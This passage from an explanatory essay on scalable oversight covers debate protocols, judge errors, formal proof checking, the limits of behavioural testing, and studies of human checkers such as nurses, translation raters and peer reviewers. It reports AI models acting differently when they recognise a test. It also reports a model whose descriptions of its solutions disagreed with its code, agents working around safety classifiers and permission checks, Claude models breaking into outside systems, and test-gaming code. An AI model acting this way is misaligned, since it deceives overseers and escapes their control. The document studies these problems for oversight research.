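for some small number ρ. Take the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two-thirds of them do. Removing the majority means overturning one-sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to go, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, a 1% doubt about each may be enough to sink it, and ρ is 100.

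This condition limits how much work the method saves. In a debate with d levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than that, and the computation it needs rises with the inverse square of the error allowed. The method therefore takes less work than writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each round. The ledger example does not meet this requirement, because every addition has to be right.

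The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. The main theorem in the first preprint relied on an incorrect definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

### How little the judge has to read

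A separate paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. The defender writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, where each step combines two bits into one. The challenger gives the number of a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads that number, then looks up the claimed result of the step and its two inputs. If there are s steps, the judge reads at most

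log₂(s) + 3 bits.

That is 33 bits for a calculation of about a billion steps and 43 bits for one of a trillion, because each doubling of the number of steps adds only one bit.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any question a debate of feasible length can settle before an efficient judge, the judge has to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. The proof uses the fact that the judge's own reasoning is also a calculation. The defender writes out how an ideal judge would reach a verdict, the challenger disputes one step, and the real judge checks that step. This bound can't be improved much, because the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

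These results assume all-powerful debaters and a judge that works like an error-free machine. They also count only what the judge reads, even though the defender still has to write down a billion results, and a person can take far longer to understand one disputed step of a legal or medical argument than to read a few bits. The method also leaves little margin for mistakes. A judge who misreads one bit in a hundred has a 28% chance of misreading at least one of 33, and may then check the wrong step.

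### Judges who make mistakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists good human input among the things debate still needs. Random human errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but systematic errors do not.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The challenger may replace the human answers to any set of questions within that share, and the defender wins only if its argument survives. An argument that depends on a single human judgement is likely to fail, while one with many separate pieces of evidence may hold up.

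But the share depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose people are wrong on one everyday question in a thousand. Debaters trained to win may learn to reduce every dispute to the kind of question people get wrong, and then the judge would be wrong nearly every time. A commenter on the post also objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so a challenger that sees the dispute first could overturn every relevant answer, leaving an honest defender no way to win. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without ground truth. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time, which helps only where extra effort brings people closer to the truth.

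In a talk titled *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, also argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, a problem called judge hacking. He wrote a paper on it the same year with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. He proposed a jury as a remedy. If five jurors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if the debaters find a type of question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) saw a related effect in panels of identical AI judges. Adding judges did not help when most of a panel held the same false belief.

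People can also make mistakes in checks they fully understand. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for such mistakes mathematically. A single AI system makes a claim, and a person tests it with a series of small checks. She accepts the claim after enough passes and rejects it at the first failure or when her time runs out. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often she carries out a check wrongly.

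One of their examples is checking a claimed product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices in the usual way takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' check instead multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes about 30,000 multiplications. A wrong product fails this check at least half the time. If the person also gets 2% of her checks wrong, a false claim passes each check at most 52% of the time, and a true claim passes at least 98% of the time, provided that the AI system answers her questions properly.

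| Checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

Extra checks, like extra checkers, let fewer false claims through but reject more true ones. Checks also have to be informative enough to outweigh the person's errors. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates one of them. A check of one requirement chosen at random has only a 1% chance of covering the violation. If the person gets 2% of checks wrong, her errors could include every check of that requirement, and repeating the checks would never expose the violation. Zhang and colleagues used an AI system in place of the person in their simulations, so their results do not show how large human error rates are.

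### Machine-checked proof, and why conduct rarely has an equivalent

Review chains can end most firmly in mathematics, where a small computer program can do the final check. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can write a second one independently and compare the results.

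People must still verify that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that uses this subtraction may not mean what a reader assumes. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but applicable to nothing. The kernel accepts both kinds of theorem. Reading a statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof, although in advanced fields a one-line statement can depend on many pages of definitions.

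On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The other 400 or so depend on human readers or fallible AI checkers. A proof checker's kernel rejects any step made invalid by a sign error, so if a withdrawn paper did have code that passed, the code must have proved something other than what the paper claimed. AI checkers can catch some errors in informal proofs. One built by Nie and colleagues reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them, which OpenAI's internal models had missed.

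Most questions about conduct are hard to state formally without changing their meaning. The coding agent from the earlier example has to fix a program without altering its tests. A simple script can confirm that the test files are unchanged, but the agent could leave them alone and write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The developer could add a rule against that, and the agent might find another way round. The developer wants the program properly repaired, and someone has to judge whether a new trick counts as a proper repair. When the intended behaviour can be described precisely, as with a sorting program, a formal proof can settle whether the code meets that description, but not whether the agent had permission to delete a colleague's files along the way.

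In the mathematical models of debate, human answers to the final questions usually define what is correct. Whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on what people think, but whether an answer about ibuprofen gives enough weight to the risk to the kidneys partly does. Medical evidence can establish how common the harm is, but people have to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much warning a patient needs.

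## Why passing every behavioural test does not prove alignment

Most evidence about alignment comes from tests, but alignment concerns what a model would do in every situation, including those nobody has tried. Testing a sorting program on one list shows only how it handles that list, whereas a proof accepted by a proof checker can establish how it handles every possible list. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

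### Different models, identical results

If 30 yes-or-no facts described everything that matters about a coding agent's situation, such as whether the deadline is close and whether anyone keeps a log, there would be 2^30 possible situations, or about 1.07 billion. A tester who tried a million of them would cover less than 0.1%. If the tester always kept a log, an agent that breaks the rules only when nobody keeps one would pass every test, just as an agent that always follows the rules would.

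Real models are less arbitrary than this, because training tends to produce habits that carry over to similar situations. A model that leaves the test files alone in a thousand varied programs will probably leave them alone in the next one. Passing a test is real evidence, but only against the kinds of misalignment that the test would have revealed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is aligned, a 9% chance that it is careless and breaks a rule in one task out of 20, and a 1% chance that it is selective and breaks rules only in situations that no tester has set up. The model then passes 100 tests. A careless model would do so only 0.6% of the time, so the chance that the model is careless drops from 9% to less than 0.1%. A selective model was certain to pass, so the chance that the model is selective rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. If the model passes another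 thousand tests of the same kind, the odds of aligned against selective will remain at the original 90 to 1.

Extra reviewers do not change those odds either. A second reviewer may find mistakes in the first reviewer's grading of the 100 transcripts, and a third may find mistakes in the second's, but none of them has seen the model in a 101st situation. Outside reviewers can face the same limit. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, was based solely on Anthropic's own report. To learn more, a reviewer has to test the model in new situations or find another kind of evidence.

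### What the undecidability results rule out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to make matters worse. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never deletes the user's files". For any program P that leaves files alone, they could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the files if P finishes. By checking whether the new program ever deletes files, they could tell whether P finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this in general. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), with harm to humans in place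 of deleted files. Melo and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to alignment itself in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

These results rule out a checker that handles every program, always returns an answer and is never wrong. Developers can still prove properties of a particular program, build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or stick to systems that are simple enough to verify. Melo and colleagues recommend the last option, and propose building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that every run ends.

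A language model performs a fixed number of steps to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) and accepts a limited amount of text, so in principle someone could test it on every input. In practice, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The number of inputs, rather than Rice's theorem, prevents exhaustive testing. A proof might cover all these inputs without trying each one, but it would need a formal statement of what aligned conduct is, and nobody has written one.

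A developer can also settle for a probabilistic claim. If a random sample shows no misbehaviour, as with the 300 approved actions in the earlier example, the developer can estimate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. That limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the sample, and only if the model would have behaved the same without a tester present.

### Models that recognise a test

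Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model that recognises a test may hide dangerous abilities or present itself as more cooperative than it is. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a task looks like a test. Because it can also recognise a test without writing this down, Anthropic looks for signs inside the model.

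In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) describes how the company checks whether a model is aware of being tested. An automated audit first puts the model through many staged scenarios. An investigator then examines each transcript with interpretability tools, which are used to infer what the model is representing from its internal activity. A judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of test awareness, 2 to 5 means the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more means the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice.

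Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 6 or more on 43% of its transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% figure itself comes from a review chain in which a tool interprets the model, an investigator interprets the tool's readings, and a judge grades the investigator's findings. There is no ground truth about what the model recognised. The score also doesn't show which choice the model made. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, or comply with one because it thinks the scenario is fictional.

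The main criticism by cheema is that Anthropic's account gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit's results. Under Anthropic's constitution for its models, a model may notice that it is being tested but should behave the same either way, so the size of the change in behaviour matters more than how often a model notices.

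Anthropic had attempted such a measurement on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers suppressed the internal patterns they associated with recognising a test, and the model became moderately more willing to deceive and to cooperate with misuse. But suppressing one of the meaningless patterns used for comparison reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much. Some of the change may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model.

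*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who picked this single task because it seemed likely to be revealing. On a wider set of tasks, an AI grader marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first thought these were false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. The descriptions turned out to give different numbers from the code.

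In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how agents on long tasks respond when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models handled these moments less well in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, a model might push past a warning because it thinks the testers are measuring persistence.

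Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Announcing a test made no significant difference, but stating its true purpose raised success substantially, and stating a false purpose lowered it. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also included a purpose, which was that the benchmark measured behaviour, so the two findings may not conflict. A developer therefore cannot correct test scores by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness, because the error can go in either direction depending on what the model believes the test is about.

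### What the companies concede

No set of outputs could settle whether a model is misaligned under Anthropic's definition. The company's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls misalignment a "latent property of a specific computation". The definition covers a model that schemes while computing a single token, even if the resulting text looks harmless.

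In the same document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it does not know about and that affects a broad range of situations. It combines several lines of evidence:

| Evidence | How unlikely it makes such misalignment, by itself |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
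| The training that the current models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment, including tests | Unlikely |

As with checkers, each extra line of evidence adds less when it shares a blind spot with the others, and a model that could conceal its misalignment might get past all four. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to be very good at such concealment. As Mowshowitz points out, the company also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

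In its section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that models' covert abilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Some forms of misalignment that appear only in particular contexts may also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The test results would look the same if any of these were true. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case even accurate results would not apply to the next model.

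Mowshowitz thinks that these concessions should have changed the conclusions more. The contexts in which a model misbehaves could include those where it is confident that nobody is testing it. He also doubts Anthropic's position that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, because the awareness would undermine it most if a model really were dangerous. Even so, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low.

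OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use, which Hsu and Arnesen describe as a way to judge how far its test results generalise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard. It adds that other safeguards, which researchers are still developing, may be needed once models can reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor.

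*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that a model that fails its tests of these two abilities almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever it is disposed to do. None of the models tested had worrying levels of either ability, but the argument gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

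### Evidence from outside the tests

If two models give the same answers for different reasons, their computations must differ. Tools that examine a model's internals could therefore reveal differences that behavioural tests cannot, if the tools work. Researchers can try them on models deliberately trained to misbehave, where they already know the misbehaviour is there. But as with planted flaws in a text, success on these models is informative only if misalignment that arises unintentionally looks similar inside. Someone also has to interpret what the tools find, and there is no independent way to confirm the interpretation for a model whose disposition is unknown.

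Training history also helps, because a developer who knows what training rewarded knows which bad habits to look for. The developer needs accurate records and an understanding of how training shapes behaviour in new situations. In its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but it judged that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Mowshowitz lists further problems disclosed in the August report, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

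The deployment record is the closest evidence to what people want to know, because it covers real situations. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no overt malice and no long-running deception.

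Such a record contains only what the monitors looked at and recognised. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of relevant transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and a fourth incident came to light only when staff were gathering files for METR. Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts and pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, but it relies on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another. It also covers only the kinds of access that people have given models so far, and a model may behave differently when it has more.

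## Experiments on people as checkers, and on checking their checks

When Anthropic searched its transcripts, it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct, but most review chains depend on a person for at least one layer. Tests with known answers show how often people miss faults.

### Checking what an AI agent did

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a log of its steps that includes screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

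In the first study, participants set the agent to work and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Adding a pizza to an online cart was much easier and went wrong in one attempt out of nine. In that case the log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

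In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished tasks using three kinds of summary that the researchers had written by hand. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary was used on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who approved a wrong answer most often said that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan, while the error may be in how the agent carried out one step.

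For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original one. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. They gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (73%) with the original interface and 37 (77%) with the new one. The paper's averages imply that the two extra correct verdicts were on right answers. Participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but the new one made them more confident in those mistakes, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. When they did catch an error, the new interface helped them find it about 40 seconds sooner.

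These are small studies of one agent. They may also overstate how well people check, since many participants in the third study redid the task in their own browser, and several said they would not do that in everyday life.

An older experiment suggested that training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts, or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at either task, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

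In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and the effect did not appear. They do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the bugs make the 2024 figures poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people.

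### Rare faults

In the second and third studies of Magentic-UI, at least half of the answers were wrong. Most reviewers of AI work encounter faults far less often, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Someone who rarely finds anything learns that "nothing there" is nearly always right, so they stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a find.

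Some of these misses may be unintended responses. In a 2007 experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, people who could correct their previous response missed few rare targets. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test cases to the ordinary work of breast-cancer radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. In a session where half of the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12% of them.

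These experiments suggest that a catch rate measured on a test set full of faults will be higher than the rate in routine work, where faults are rare. Searching an X-ray differs from reading a log of an agent's actions, so the experiments don't measure how many faults a code reviewer would miss if only one item in a thousand had a fault. Apart from any effect on pay, planted faults can help by making faults less rare for the reviewer.

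### A second nurse

Hospitals have long had two nurses verify the drug, the dose and the patient before giving certain medicines. In an independent double check, neither nurse tells the other what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse shares details first ("this is five milligrams of morphine"), so the second is closer to confirming the first nurse's answer than to checking the medicine independently.

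*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covered 13 studies and rated three as good. It found little compelling evidence that double-checking reduces errors. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

Among the good studies, the one closest to a laboratory test put 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. One group handled insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and the other handled midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check.

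| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Double-checking looks valuable in these figures, although two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. With so few pairs, the difference in catching the dose error could be due to chance. Nurses may also take more care with insulin whatever the policy is.

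The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, or about one fewer error per 1,160 doses. Some kinds of error were counted only if staff reported them, so the true rates were probably higher. A trial of insulin injections had a worse problem because it counted errors differently in each group. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in patient records. Any reluctance to report would have made double-checking look better than it was. Even so, the difference between the groups was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many injections.

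Watching nurses at work helps explain why the benefit is so hard to find. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time.

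The result was different when checking was optional. Nurses double-checked about a quarter of these doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without one. Less experienced nurses asked for a second check more often, so they may have used it when they were unsure. But the comparison is not randomised, and nurses who ask for a check may be more careful anyway.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses do or do not carry out the check. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms hindered checking, as did a belief that the risk was low. Sometimes no second nurse was free. The reviewers also warn that a second signature on a record does not show that the second nurse checked independently. Koyama and colleagues add that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the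 other, as Sagan feared guards might, and that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, which observers saw happen in the simulation.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, agreed that there were few good studies but disagreed about what hospitals should do. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, its reply, defends independent checks in selected cases. The Sydney figures are evidence against requiring a second check everywhere and assuming it will be independent. They do not contradict the institute's position, because there were too few independent checks to measure their effect.

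### Planted errors in translation ratings

Raters of machine translation do a job much closer to that of the human rater of ibuprofen answers. They mark each error in a translation and grade it as major or minor. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review a finished set of marks, which they could delete, change or add to. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or an automatic system, and nobody told the translators which.

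The table gives their changes for Chinese-to-English translations, as percentages of the marks already there.

| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% | 30.1% |
| Another rater | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Automatic system | 28.7% | 23.3% | 48.0% | 173.8% |

Even raters who reviewed their own work added nearly a third as many marks as they had made the first time. The second pass helped mainly by finding errors that the first had missed. A rater who only confirms or changes an existing grade may never look for such errors.

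Riley and colleagues also planted false marks in one document for each language pair. Each mark labelled one or two randomly chosen words as a major error, in a place where none of three earlier raters had marked anything. The second raters left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese-to-English document and 24.8% in the English-to-German one. The researchers had expected almost none. A few raters accounted for much of the total. The median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one kept 78.8%. A team average would not have shown that one rater was accepting most of the false marks.

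The test involved only experienced professionals and news articles. It measured whether people remove a false accusation, and it had no answer key for the different task of spotting a real error in a passage that the first rater left unmarked.

### When the label says "AI"

The translators did not know whether they were correcting a person or a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether knowing makes a difference, in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

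Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposal was too harsh for some teachers' piece of work, which had four correct answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the others', which had only one correct answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an algorithm had. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

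| Proposed mark | Average distance when attributed to a colleague | Average distance when attributed to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair score under the algorithm label than under the human label. The gap was 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the distance under the human label, and 0.20 points, or about 14%, without adjustment. When the mark was lenient, there was no significant difference between the labels, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.3 points in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

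The label mattered less than the proposed mark. A teacher who kept the proposed 5 would have been 3 points off the fair mark of 8. On average, teachers ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points off, even though they had a list showing which answers were right. Some may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8, but the label effect remained when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point.

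It is unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left the harsh mark alone because the AI label made the grader seem more competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications of that choice. The effect appeared among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

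The experiment gave each teacher a single hypothetical exercise and made the right answer unusually easy to find. It isolates the effect of the label, but provides little evidence of how teachers would grade a stack of ambiguous essays late in the evening.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

Teachers could compare the proposed mark with a list of correct answers. Where no such list exists, organisations often measure how frequently two reviewers agree and treat high agreement as a sign of quality.

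Suppose two raters each check the same 100 answers about ibuprofen. Fourteen answers give an unclear dose, and each rater flags 12 of them, including ten that both flag. Ten other answers leave out the risk to the kidneys, and both raters approve these because neither knows about the risk. The raters agree on 96 of the 100 answers, but they are both wrong about ten of those. If a third rater flags the same unclear doses as the first and also flags the ten missing warnings, she agrees with the first on only 90 answers. A manager looking for outliers would single her out, although she is the most accurate of the three.

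Disagreement between reviewers is more informative about their errors than agreement is. If a question has two possible answers and only one is right, then when two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two reviewers who disagree on 14% of such questions therefore have an average error rate of at least 7%. High agreement sets no upper limit on their error rate, because both can give the same wrong answer.

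Scientific peer review shows how much experts can disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's picks.

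Kim and colleagues then had 45 scientists judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours and covered 2,960 separate criticisms, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models of late 2025. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had backed it with enough evidence.

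For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, 88.0% on whether the evidence was sufficient and 59.9% on how significant it was. Agreement on significance may have been lower partly because the scale had three levels and experts can value different things in a paper.

The 85.8% needs some care as well, because the scientists called most criticisms correct. Two people who said "correct" 89% of the time at random would agree on about 80% of cases. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

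κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82. They point out that kappa can be low simply because one verdict is very common.

Both numbers come from the same verdicts, most of which approved the criticism. If each scientist called about 11% of criticisms incorrect, which fits the published figures, then when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other agreed only about a third of the time. The scientists were consistent in approving criticisms but much less consistent in rejecting them. Statistics of this kind would not have exposed the ibuprofen raters, whose kappa is 0.81.

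The comparison of human and AI reviews depends on these verdicts. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. But they judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewers'. The scientists could probably tell which reviews were by AI, because those followed a fixed format of a claim followed by quotations. Goulas and colleagues' result suggests that this knowledge can affect a verdict.

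The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by two reviewers, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. The gap is partly due to length, because human reviews were about twice as long and so produced many more pairs that could not match. Even so, replacing a paper's three human reviewers with the three models would have preserved only 46% of the points the people raised.

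## Experiments on people helped by AI

Most methods of scalable oversight keep a person in the review chain and give them an AI assistant. To test whether this helps, researchers can compare people who have the assistant with people who don't, and with the assistant alone. The assisted people should be right more often than both. If they beat only the unaided people, removing the person and accepting the AI's verdicts would give more correct results. Researchers need to know the right answers to make either comparison.

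In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for code. Their AI critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to reject some of its false alarms.

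### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

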